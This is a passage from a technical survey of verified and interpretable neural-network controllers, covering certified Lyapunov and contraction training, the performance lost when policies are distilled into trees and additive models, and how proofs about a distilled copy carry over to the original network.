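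The largest test was a drone with six state variables, its position and velocity in three dimensions. The controller had hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons, and each variable could start anywhere in a range of width 1. After 3,000 training rounds, none of the boxes touched either of two obstacles over 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. Chaudhury and colleagues did not try to find an invariant set in this experiment. The controller sets acceleration directly, so the model leaves out the tilt a real quadrotor needs to move sideways.

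The loss enforces safety only through a penalty, so training may end with a network that fails the check. The final boxes show whether the network passes, because they are valid bounds even if training didn't succeed. The method uses no reward, so it has no return to compare with an ordinary policy's.

### Training a controller together with a Lyapunov function

Reachable sets give guarantees for a fixed number of steps, unless one of the sets is invariant. A Lyapunov function gives a guarantee for unlimited time. One way to find such a function is to represent both it and the controller as networks and train them together until the Lyapunov function V decreases at every state in the region.

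The older way to do this is counterexample-guided training, much like the repair method for decision trees. It searches for states where V does not decrease, adds them to the training data, and continues training. Its drawbacks, according to Li and colleagues, are that it usually needs a carefully designed starting point and that the finished networks may be hard to verify even if no counterexample remains.

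Certified training uses bounds over whole boxes of states instead of individual states. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Li et al., 2024) describes a version that starts with a set of boxes covering the region. For each box, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the required condition holds. The loss is the average shortfall of these bounds below zero, so boxes that already pass contribute nothing. If training can't raise a box's bound above zero, the method splits the box in two and puts both halves back into the training set. It can choose where to split by estimating which variable most influences the bound.

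The controller u = −0.7x with V = x² shows how cutting lowers the loss. The margin is x² − (1.2x + u)², and naive intervals give these lower bounds for it:

| Range of x | Lower bound on x² | Upper bound on (next x)² | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.72 | −0.47 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
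| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Verification fails on the whole range, but after two cuts it succeeds on all three pieces. The loss falls from 0.47 to 0.03 after the first cut and to zero after the second, even though the controller does not change. In real training the weights also change, so the method can improve the networks or refine the bounds.

By the same arithmetic, the range from 0.25 to 0.5 also takes three pieces, as does every further halving, so no finite number of pieces reaches zero. Li and colleagues therefore allow a tiny tolerance or leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Their continuous-time test, from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025), requires V to fall wherever it is between a small level c₁ and a larger level c₂. It also requires the plant to move inwards wherever this region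 meets the edge of the verifier's box. Together these conditions prove that every trajectory from the larger region enters the small one in finite time and stays there, but not that it reaches the target exactly.

On a model of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced networks that the verifier checked five times as fast as networks from counterexample-guided training. Li and colleagues give this ratio without the absolute times or the sizes of the proven regions, so readers can infer little from it about how far the method scales.

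### A ten-variable quadrotor

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller with a different kind of certificate, which shows that the closed loop is contracting. This means that any two of its trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate. Under u = −0.7x, for example, the gap between two trajectories of the one-line plant halves at each step, wherever they start. For more complicated plants, the gap may shrink only under a suitable measure of distance, called a metric, which can vary with the state. They trained one network as the controller and another as the metric.

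Contraction is useful for following planned routes. If the plan has state x′ and action u′ at some moment and the machine is actually in state x, it applies π(x) − π(x′) + u′, which is the planned action plus a correction for the difference between x and x′. Under certain conditions on the metric, the same proof covers every feasible plan that stays far enough inside the region.

For ten state variables, the condition for contraction is that vᵀGv must not be positive for any vector v, where G is a 10 × 10 matrix that depends on the state. The verifier bounds each of the matrix's 100 entries over a region. Checking every combination of lowest and highest entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Harapanahalli and colleagues use a theorem from 1994 that reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, without losing precision. The number still doubles with each added state variable, so 20 variables would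 take about a million cases.

The way the condition is written also affects how tightly it can be bounded. With one state variable, the expression has the form 2(aJa + ab + ca²), where a is between 0.5 and 1, b between −2 and −1.5, J between −1 and 1, and c is 0.5. Bounding each product separately gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't rule out positive values. Rewriting the expression as 2a(b + a(J + c)) gives a range from −5 to 0, which proves the condition. The two expressions are equal at every point, but the second gives a tighter range because a appears fewer times in it.

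The quadrotor's state consists of position, velocity, thrust and three angles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training started on a region a hundredth of the final size in each direction. Each time the loss reached zero, the proof for the current region was complete and the region was enlarged. After 644 seconds in total on a desktop computer, the proof covered positions within 10 of the centre along each axis, velocities up to 5, thrust within a third of its hovering value, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. At the guaranteed rate of 0.1, the distance between trajectories, as measured by the metric, halves about every 7 seconds.

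The guarantee holds only while the trajectories, and the shortest path between them under the metric, stay inside this region, so the region is not a region of attraction. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not prove that the trajectories and path stay inside, and in simulation some trajectories left the region before returning. They give a sufficient condition: if every state within distance R of the plan lies inside the region, the guarantee covers starting states within R√(a/b), where a and b are lower and upper limits on the metric. Here a = 1 and b = 50, which gives 0.14R. For a quadrotor hovering at the centre, the nearest edge is the limit on roll and pitch, 0.39 radians away. The condition therefore covers only starting states within about 0.055 of hovering, measured over all ten variables together, although the region is 20 wide in position. The full set of starting states that the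 guarantee covers may be much larger, but finding it would require computing shortest paths under the metric.

The proof also places no limit on the control inputs. A real quadrotor's motors have limits, which can shrink the region of attraction, as they did on the one-line plant. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave to future work both these limits and a proof that trajectories stay in the region.

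## How much performance is lost

Published losses from distillation range from nothing to more than half of the teacher's return, and some students outperform their teachers. Two studies from 2026 show how the results can differ so much.

### A wind farm on the Belgian grid

A wind farm sells its expected output in advance. If it delivers more or less than it sold, it settles the difference at an imbalance price, which is unknown until the 15-minute settlement period ends. When the grid has too much power, this price can be negative, and the farm then earns money by reducing its output. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to choose the farm's output each minute. Its five inputs were the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance,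 the farm's deviation so far in the period, the farm's estimated forecast error and the minute.

The additive model distilled from the network sums curves that each depend on one input and surfaces that each depend on two, so a person can plot every term. The full version had five curves and ten surfaces. A second version had one curve and six surfaces, chosen so that a market expert could justify each effect. For example, the full version raised output whenever the farm had already delivered more than it sold. That makes sense if the farm is following a deliberate strategy, but not if the surplus came from a bad forecast. The expert version therefore used the surplus and the forecast error together.

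Training used 18 months of Belgian market data and measurements from Norther, a 370-megawatt offshore farm. The simulated test covered the next six months. Costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity per settlement period. Fidelity is the share of the variance in the network's actions that the student explains.

| Controller | Fidelity | Mean cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | – |
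| Price threshold | – | 1.47 | 54% |
| Tree of depth 2 | 38% | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 45% | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, full | 61% | 0.36 | 89% |
| Additive model, expert | 57% | 0.63 | 80% |
| Additive model, expert and weighted | 57% | 0.58 | 82% |
| Network (teacher) | – | 0.21 | 93% |

The price-threshold rule is common in the industry. It sets output to the minimum when the price estimate is below −186 euros per megawatt-hour, to full available power when the estimate is above 230, and to the scheduled level otherwise.

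The best expert model explained only 57% of the variance in the network's actions but kept 88% of the network's saving. Much of the behaviour it failed to copy was therefore probably worth little. Even a large tree ensemble that nobody could read explained only 72% of the variance. The additive form cost 0.15 euros (from 0.21 to 0.36), and the restriction to justifiable terms cost another 0.27.

The weighted version counts errors more heavily where the teacher earned more than the threshold rule would have. This lowered the cost by 8% without changing fidelity. Bruninx and colleagues give no margin of error for the means, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The averages also don't show the largest cost in a single period, which was 193 euros under every student, 196 under the network and 212 with no control.

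### A tree that outscored its teacher

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations. The network can choose among 219 actions, most of which redirect power by moving equipment between busbars within a substation. They distilled the network into a decision tree and into a random forest of 100 trees. They then ran 100 test episodes, each lasting up to three weeks of simulated time.

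| | No action | Network (teacher) | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | – | – | 199 | 190,628 |
| Agreement with the teacher's preferred action | – | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Mean reward | 1,821 | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Episodes that lasted three weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |

The teacher had not finished learning after only 200,000 training steps, and it still sampled its actions from its probabilities, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree also learned only from states in which some line carried more than 85% of its limit, so it used its leaves for situations that mattered. Dmitruka and Freivalds offer both points as explanations for the tree's better performance. Their comparison does not include a run in which the teacher always took its most probable action, which would have separated the effect of randomness from that of distillation. The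 study is therefore weak evidence that trees control grids better than networks do, and better evidence that a mediocre teacher can be good enough to distill.

The task also suited a small student. The teacher mostly chose one of two actions, and a branch near the top of the tree predicts one of those actions for 89.6% of the samples. The forest agreed with the teacher much less often than the tree did but earned almost the same reward.

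### Results across tasks

The table below combines these two studies with results for other tasks and kinds of student. SAC, PPO and TD3 are reinforcement-learning algorithms. The trees listed for Ringer and Tokic are their initial trees, before pruning, with up to 1,024 leaves.

| Study | Task | Teacher | Student | Teacher's score | Student's score | Loss | Proven of the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
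| Bruninx and colleagues, 2026 | Wind farm (cost) | SAC network | additive model, 7 terms | 0.21 | 0.58 | 12% of the saving | nothing |
| Bruninx and colleagues, 2026 | Wind farm (cost) | SAC network | tree of depth 3 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 18% of the saving | nothing |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026 | Power grid | PPO network | tree, 100 leaves | 4,530 | 5,584 | 23% gain | nothing |
| Ringer and Tokic, 2026 | Swimming robot | TD3 network | tree | 355 | 355 | none | nothing |
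| Ringer and Tokic, 2026 | Cart-pole | PPO network | tree | 500 | 488 | 2% | nothing |
| Ringer and Tokic, 2026 | Pendulum | PPO network | tree | −174 | −207 | 33 points | nothing |
| Ringer and Tokic, 2026 | Lunar landing, continuous | SAC network | tree | 262 | 236 | 10% | nothing |
| Ringer and Tokic, 2026 | Lunar landing, discrete | PPO network | tree | 149 | 233 | 56% gain | nothing |
| Ringer and Tokic, 2026 | Half-cheetah | SAC network | tree | 8,898 | 5,023 | 44% | nothing |
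| Ringer and Tokic, 2026 | Two-legged walker | SAC network | tree | 3,917 | 1,815 | 54% | nothing |
| Zolman and colleagues, 2024 | Drag reduction | network | cubic polynomial | 8.7% | 3.7% | 57% | nothing |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Oscillator (safe starts) | two mixed controllers | one smooth network | 98% | 98.8% | none | stays in an invariant set |
| Verma and colleagues, 2018 | Racing lap, Aalborg | network | short program | 1:50 | 2:39 | 45% slower | limits on the accelerator command |
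| Bastani and colleagues, 2018 | Toy Pong | network | tree, 31 nodes | 250 | 250 | none | never loses, after a repair |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2018 | Half-cheetah | PPO network | tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 | 4% | nothing |

Percentages are only roughly comparable between tasks because each score has a different zero point. For example, the wind farm's expert model loses 12% of the saving, but its remaining cost is almost three times the network's. Some differences are also small compared with the variation between episodes. The pendulum tree's score varied by 212 points, so a gap of 33 means little. The walker tree's score varied by 1,061 points.

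The two half-cheetah results show that a small loss doesn't imply a good student. The 2018 tree lost 4% of its teacher's return of 4,189. The 2026 tree lost 44%, but its teacher was so much better that the tree still scored 5,023. The simulators may have differed slightly.

The closed-loop proofs in the table are for simple plants with few state variables. The recent studies with the hardest tasks did not attempt proofs, so the table doesn't show how much return a proven controller would lose on a walking robot. Repairing a tree so that it passes more of a verifier's checks can lower the return further, as it did for König and colleagues on cart-pole.

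### When a tree stops being readable

The half-cheetah tree of 2018 contains 4,878 tests. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 13 hours to read them all. Robustness checks on DAgger's Pong tree showed that a verifier can still handle a tree of about this size.

Following a single decision through a tree means reading far fewer tests than reading the whole tree, because each decision uses only one path. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) estimated the effort of each without human readers. They distilled existing networks into about 40,000 small policies and rewrote each one as plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison written out. They used the time the program took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following a decision, and the program's size in bytes as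 a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

Trees were easier than networks when measured by time, but a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No form gave the best balance of simplicity and return on every task. A small network did best on lunar landing and a tree on Pong. In a separate test of networks alone, verification time grew exponentially with network size. The queries were random and covered only which actions the network could take in a given box of states, so the test did not involve the closed loop.

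These measures do not account for what the tests mean. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that people may find a larger tree with familiar variables easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure variables, and call for studies with human readers.

Reading a policy that is small enough to read can reveal things that its return doesn't. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a tree to reach a goal in a small grid world while avoiding lava. The tree solved the task every time, but the tests at its nodes showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not step into lava. It got stuck once the goal and lava moved. Policies that nobody could read failed in the same way, but people couldn't find the cause by looking at them. When the tree was retrained with random positions, the new tree looked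 for the goal.

The wind farm's price curve also had an unexpected sharp cut in output for prices between −200 and −150 euros, deeper than the cut on either side. Bruninx and colleagues found in the data that the final price was more likely to be negative in this range. They suspect that other companies' threshold rules take effect only at prices below it.

Some methods can shrink a tree with a guaranteed limit on the loss. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, give an example in which a robot crosses a hillside grid and slides south on 10% of its moves. An exact tree for the best controller had 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions for states the robot never reaches, and making similar reductions, cut the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. Allowing the probability of success to fall by at most 0.001 cut it to five nodes, and this tree sends the robot up to the border, then right,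 then down. The tool checks each finished tree against the model, so the limit is proven. It works only on models with finitely many states and known probabilities. The limit also applies only to the overall result from the starting state, so the tree may still act badly in states the robot rarely reaches.

### Whether to distil at all

Marton and colleagues argue against distilling a trained network because the policy that runs is then not the one that was optimized, and the conversion can lose information. Their method, SYMPOL, trains a decision tree directly. Each test in the tree rounds the output of a smooth function to a yes or no, and the training algorithm computes gradients from the smooth function, ignoring the rounding. Each node also has a score for every input and tests the input with the highest score, so training can change which input a node tests. A neural network still estimates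 the return during training, but only the tree runs afterwards.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) uses a different method called DTPO. It runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and works out how the action probabilities should change in each state visited. It then fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities and keeps it only if it improves the training objective.

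The first five rows of the table are from Marton and colleagues, who distilled trees of depth 8 with a form of DAgger. The last four are from Vos and Verwer, who used VIPER and limited all trees to 16 leaves. The network is the teacher in each case.

| Task | Trained directly | Distilled | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar landing | −57 | −150 | 241 |
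| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous torque | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Cart-pole | 494 | 367 | 306 |
| Acrobot | −85 | −87 | −66 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 414 | 444 | 599 |
| Pendulum, two torques | −628 | −207 | −154 |

SYMPOL's trees did much better on lunar landing and the continuous pendulum, and they were smaller, averaging about 50 nodes compared with 292. But direct training removes only the loss from conversion. On lunar landing, SYMPOL's tree still scored almost 300 points less than the network and did not reach 200, the usual threshold for solving the task.

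The case for distillation is that a teacher makes learning easier. Bastani and colleagues take this argument from research on compressing classifiers, which suggests that large networks do better mainly because they are easier to train, and that simpler models could often represent an equally good solution. Results on two pendulum tasks show that distillation and direct training can each miss good trees that the other finds. The two-torque task supports the case for distillation, since VIPER found a 16-leaf tree that scores −207, while direct training reached only −628. On the continuous task, direct training with SYMPOL found a small tree that performed far better than the larger one distillation produced.

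The result of distillation also depends on the teacher. In the comparison by Vos and Verwer, VIPER's cart-pole teacher averaged only 306, so its tree outscored it with only 367. Even a high-scoring teacher can produce a poor tree. Marton and colleagues trained two cart-pole networks with different algorithms. Both networks scored a perfect 500, but the depth-8 trees distilled from them scored 476 and 223. They suggest that the second network's behaviour was less settled and so harder to copy, but they didn't test this.

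They also compared VIPER with distillation that gives every state the same weight. With trees of depth 8, VIPER scored 480 on cart-pole and −169 on lunar landing, while the equal-weight version scored 476 and −150. VIPER's weighting, which greatly affected tree size on Pong, had little effect on these scores.

Distilled decision trees may lose less performance when each test can combine several features. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that trees with such tests matched their teachers.

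### What return hides

A tree with a fixed action in each leaf can earn a perfect return without the system ever settling. For example, the tree for the one-line plant outputs 0.6 when x ≤ 0 and −0.6 otherwise. If the reward is one point for every step in which |x| is at most 1, both this tree and the linear controller u = −0.7x earn every point from any start in that range. The linear controller brings the state and the action towards zero, but the tree's action always has magnitude 0.6, and after the first step it never has the same sign more than twice in a row.

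More leaves would make the oscillation smaller but could not remove it. The plant can rest at zero only if the tree outputs zero there, and the tree then outputs zero for every other state in the same leaf. Those states grow by a fifth at each step until they leave the leaf, and another leaf pushes them back. A leaf with a linear formula avoids this, and Bastani and colleagues used such leaves in the cart-pole tree that they proved stable. Two of their other trees had a fixed action in each leaf and earned perfect returns, but the one for cart-pole was unstable, and the one for toy Pong could make the paddle oscillate and miss the ball.

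*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) describes a student project on a simulated inverted pendulum. A tree of depth 7 balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 tests, but it reversed the force much more often than its smooth teacher did. This rapid switching is plausible, but the reported oscillation of about 0.5 radians in each direction is not, because an episode ends when the pole tilts by about 0.21 radians.

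Rapid switching wears out motors and gears, and a return that counts only survival does not penalize it. The power-grid study has a similar limitation. In one episode, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Simple controllers can still be smooth, however. Verma and colleagues found that their racing programs, which compute continuous actions from formulas, could drive more smoothly than neural networks.

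### What predicts the loss

How much performance a tree loses depends heavily on the type of action. On the pendulum, a 16-leaf tree choosing between two torques came within 54 points of its teacher. With continuous torque, trees averaging 388 nodes fell 663 points short. The two results come from different researchers and distillation methods, so the action type may not explain all of the difference.

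The number of actuators probably matters too. The swimming robot has two and lost no performance, while the half-cheetah and the walker have six and lost about half of theirs. If one tree sets all six torques and each torque needs only three levels, there are 729 possible combinations, so a tree with 1,024 leaves has little more than one leaf for each.

The half-cheetah and the walker also have more state variables than the swimming robot (17 compared with 8), so these results can't separate the two causes. Kohler and colleagues tried to predict from a task's properties how simple a good student could be. The number of state variables was the strongest predictor for both of their measures, although they had only 16 tasks. Fairly simple students solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, but none solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180. The students in that study were small, with at most 256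 leaves in a tree or two layers of 16 neurons in a network.

The choice of inputs can make up for some of this loss. Al-Tamari and Kadour added an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular speed, which let a single test in an ordinary tree draw a slanted boundary. Trees also do well when the inputs are categories. In Marton and colleagues' grid worlds, where the inputs describe nearby objects, distilled trees of depth 8 matched the network to within 0.01 or beat it on four of five tasks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also finds trees best suited to categorical tasks. In the power grid, the tree relied mostly on which busbar each element was connected to, while its teacher relied on line loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such rules may fail if the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

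The limit on a tree's size can determine the result by itself. On discrete lunar landing, distilled trees scored −150 at depth 8 in one study and 233 with up to 1,024 leaves in another, although the two studies used different teachers. Ringer and Tokic found that most tasks have a size below which the return falls sharply. Their cart-pole tree kept its return with six leaves, but they expect the walker would have needed more than 1,024. Nobody has a formula for this size, so engineers have to find it by measuring the return of trees of several sizes.

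## When the distilled copy is proven but the original network runs

Engineers may verify a student but keep the teacher on the machine, because the teacher performs better or because it reads inputs, such as camera images, that no verifier can handle. The student is then a surrogate. Carrying its proof over to the teacher takes three premises:

1. The student's closed loop has the property on the plant model.
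2. The teacher's actions are close to the student's.
3. The property survives differences of that size.

If all three hold, the teacher's closed loop also has the property on the model. The student's proof alone is not enough. In toy Pong, the tree failed in a way that its teacher did not, and in the robot task with walls, one of the networks was unsafe although the tree ensembles were safe. Exact conversion into a tree avoids the problem because the two controllers never differ. Any other student needs a measure of closeness to the teacher that matches the margin in its proof.

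### Why high agreement can hide a failure

Suppose the plant is next x = 1.2x + u, x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and |x| > 2 is unsafe. The student is u = −0.7x, which halves x at every step, so x never becomes unsafe. The teacher outputs the same u as the student, except that it outputs 2 whenever x is between 0.50 and 0.51. The next x is then at least 2.6, which is unsafe.

If the starting states are uniformly random, 0.5% of them lie in that band, and the student never enters it from any other start. In 200-step runs under the student, the two controllers disagree on one decision in 40,000, which gives a fidelity of 99.9975%. Yet the teacher fails from one start in 200. A teacher that applies u = −0.9x differs from the student at every state except zero but is safe from every start.

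The teacher with the bad band fails as often as any teacher with the same fidelity could. Two deterministic controllers that start in the same state follow the same path until they first disagree, so if the student is safe, the teacher can fail only in runs that contain a disagreement. If the controllers disagree on a fraction ε of decisions, at most a fraction Hε of runs with H steps contain a disagreement. Here Hε is 200/40,000, or 0.5%, which equals the teacher's failure rate, so fidelity alone can't give a better bound.

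### A drone team with 97.9% fidelity

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal apply the whole argument to teams of simulated drones. Up to seven drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets. At each step, every drone chooses one of five moves and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within 8 cells.

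A separate tree was fitted to each drone's network. With five drones, trees that used only the 14 raw measurements agreed with the networks on 78.2% of held-out decisions. Adding distances and other spatial features raised agreement to 89.4%, message features raised it to 94.7%, and task features such as the time remaining raised it to 97.9%.

They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that computes the probability of events in systems with finitely many states. The model includes the remaining disagreements between the trees and the network as noise. At each leaf, the drone takes the leaf's action with a probability based on how often the network agreed there on held-out data, and otherwise takes a different action at random.

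Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that this leaf model is formally conservative. It treats the network's disagreements with the distilled copy as random, when they are systematic. If the network always turns a drone towards its neighbour in one rare arrangement of drones, the model spreads that error over all the states in the leaf and over four alternative moves, some of which may be harmless.

Five drones together have too many possible states for PRISM, so the safety check covers two at a time. It represents the other drones by movement frequencies from 1,000 separate runs, sorted into 48 kinds of situation. Four of these situations never occurred in the runs, and the typical one had 87 samples. Adding up the collision probabilities of all the pairs gives an upper limit on the team's collision probability, if each pair's probability is correct.

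The five-drone model met the limits for 16 of 18 properties, including all five for safety. To find out whether the results carry over, Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and reported on six of the properties.

| Property | Required | Trees (model checking) | Networks (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
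| Minimum separation kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in time | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The three safety results differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, and all six verdicts are the same for the trees and the networks. The networks also did slightly better than the model on every property. The random moves explain part of this, since removing them from the model brings its safety figures closer to the simulated ones.

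The evidence has gaps, however. The table omits two of the five safety properties, deadlock and loss of contact between drones. The two results about coordination and full capture differ by about 4 points. Farooq and Iqbal also report that the networks succeed at the task in 73.8% of episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the 48.2% in which they capture all the targets.

At 97.9% fidelity, each drone's tree and network also disagree about four times on average in a 200-step run. If disagreements were independent, only 1.4% of such runs would contain none. Farooq and Iqbal give the same Hε bound as above but call it vacuous, because it limits the probability of a collision to 420%. For the bound to prove the 1% limit, a tree could disagree with its network on at most one decision in about 29,000, or one in about 140,000 if the decisions of all five drones are counted.

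The safety results match better than the bound suggests partly because only 7% of the disagreements were in states with another drone within two cells. Most (68%) were in crowded areas with at least three drones in communication range. But in a full-length run with five drones, that 7% is still about 1.5 disagreements per run, far more than the number of collisions. Most of these disagreements must have been harmless, and only the simulations of the networks show this.

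For seven drones, the probabilities for the 21 pairs add up to a collision risk of 0.41%, compared with 0.38% in simulation. Errors in the movement frequencies could raise this total. Farooq and Iqbal allow an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for all 21, which would bring the total to 2.09%. They wrongly conclude that it would stay well below the 1% limit. To keep the total within 1%, the error per pair would have to be at most 0.028 points.

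The 0.08 figure is the change in the collision estimate when the data for the movement frequencies was halved, so it is not a proven bound either. If it refers to the whole team's risk, multiplying it by 21 greatly overstates the error. The paper proposes replacing each frequency with a 99% confidence interval and predicts that this would raise the five-drone collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The intervals would account for sampling error in the model, but the difference between trees and networks would still be assessed only by simulation.

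The results for drones that sent continuous messages are another reason for caution. The trees' fidelity was only about 85% to 86%, and their models met 13 or 14 of the 18 properties, although the networks completed the task almost as often as those with discrete messages. The lower count may be due to worse networks or worse copies. The reported simulations cover only the networks with discrete messages, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

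### Treating the difference as a disturbance

A proof about the student can apply in full to the teacher if the difference between their actions has a worst-case bound. The teacher's action is then the student's action plus a bounded error, and control engineers have long had methods for proving that a loop tolerates such errors.

Suppose the system is next x = 1.2x + u, the student is u = −0.9x, and the teacher's action is within 0.07 of the student's whenever |x| is at most 1. Under the teacher, the next x is then 0.3x plus an error of at most 0.07 in either direction. Its absolute value is therefore at most 0.37, so the 0.07 bound is enough to prove that the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant under the teacher too.

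The same error is too large if the student is u = −0.25x. The next x is then 0.95x plus the error, so x can go from 1 to 1.02, which is outside the interval. If the teacher always pushed 0.07 further to the right than the student, x would keep increasing and approach 1.4.

| Student | Next x under the student | Largest error for which −1 to 1 stays invariant | Where x ends up with errors of at most 0.07 |
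|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.9x | 0.3x | 0.7 | within 0.1 of zero |
| u = −0.7x | 0.5x | 0.5 | within 0.14 of zero |
| u = −0.25x | 0.95x | 0.05 | possibly outside the interval |

All three students are stable, so an engineer can't tell from stability alone how much error the proof tolerates. The last column also shows that convergence to exactly zero does not carry over to the teacher. The teacher may keep making a small error near the target, so the bound can prove only that x ends up close to the target.

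Errors of this kind can be small only when actions are continuous. The drones choose between discrete moves, and a cart-pole controller may choose between full force left and full force right. When two such controllers disagree, the error is the full difference between their actions, no matter how similar the networks' internal scores are.

### Networks that inherit a proof from predictive control

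The error argument works in either direction, but researchers have developed it furthest where the teacher is the proven controller and the student is the network that runs on the machine. The teacher is usually a robust version of model predictive control, which keeps each planned state a margin inside the limits so that a bounded disturbance can't push the real state outside them. Researchers replace it with a network because evaluating a network is much faster than computing a new plan at every step.

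Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, showed how to choose training data that guarantee a maximum error everywhere. Let L₁ and L₂ be the Lipschitz constants of the predictive controller and the network. Suppose the network's error is at most e at every training point, and every state is within a distance δ of some training point. Moving from that point to the state changes the predictive controller's action by at most L₁δ and the network's by at most L₂δ. The error at any state is therefore at most

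e + (L₁ + L₂)δ.

For example, suppose L₁ + L₂ = 2, the error at the training points is at most 0.01, and the proof allows an error of up to 0.07. Then δ can be 0.03, and 34 evenly spaced points are enough to cover the interval from −1 to 1. If the predictive controller is robust to input errors of up to 0.07, the network also keeps the system stable and within the set of states where a valid plan exists.

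Fewer points are needed if the network is smoother or fits the data better. The 2025 paper therefore adds the predictive controller's slope at each training point to the training targets. In a pendulum experiment, this lowered both the error at the training points and the network's Lipschitz constant.

The original theorem requires the predictive controller to have a single Lipschitz constant over the whole state space, which nonlinear predictive controllers do not always have. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) relaxes this condition by requiring the controller to be smooth only within regions, but each state then needs a nearby training point in its own region.

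They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations. The controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1 and 1.5 moles per litre. They chose a maximum error of 0.05, a tenth of that range, and designed the predictive controller to tolerate it along with a small external disturbance. By the formula in the paper, this tolerance requires the planned concentrations nine steps ahead to stay about 0.05 inside each limit, which removes a quarter of the permitted range.

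The estimated Lipschitz constant of the predictive controller was 3.15, and training kept the network's below 3.5. With an allowed error of 0.01 at the training points, δ had to be about 0.006, which required 6.4 million training points for a network with only 96 hidden neurons. In 100 test runs, there were no violations, and the largest error was 0.00086, nearly 60 times smaller than the overall limit. The network was about 35 times as fast as the predictive controller.

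The allowance for states between training points accounts for 0.04 of the gap between 0.00086 and 0.05. Halving δ to reduce this allowance multiplies the number of points by 16 when there are four state variables. Covering 12 variables as densely would take over 10²⁰ points.

The certificate also depends on numbers that Alsmeier and colleagues estimated rather than proved. They measured the predictive controller's slope at 10,000 points and took the largest value as its Lipschitz constant, although the slope may be larger elsewhere. The finished network fits its training points better than required, so the limit of 0.05 would still hold if the true constant were as high as about 4.6. They also estimated the controller's invariant set from a grid and did not prove that every state has a training point in its own smooth region. The certificate remains incomplete until these conditions are proven,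 though the tests support it.

A proof about a controller does not carry over to a network that imitates it unless there is an explicit limit on the imitation error. In *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) construct a controller that satisfies any number of linear conditions on the action, such as the condition for a barrier function, at every state where they can all be met. They then train a network to reproduce it. A large enough network can come arbitrarily close to the original, but they acknowledge that a given network may still violate the conditions at some states. One solution is to build the conditions into the network's architecture, though its actions may then no longer vary smoothly with the state.

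### Checking two networks against each other

When designers cannot choose an existing controller network's training data to suit a proof, they can use a verifier to directly bound the difference between its output and that of its distilled copy. In this form of equivalence checking, both networks receive the same state, an extra layer subtracts one output from the other, and the verifier checks whether the difference can exceed the permitted error anywhere in a given set of states.

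This question involves only the networks, not the plant, so the large teacher appears in the calculation only once. A direct closed-loop proof would need a copy of the teacher for every time step. With this approach, the closed-loop proof involves only the student and an error term.

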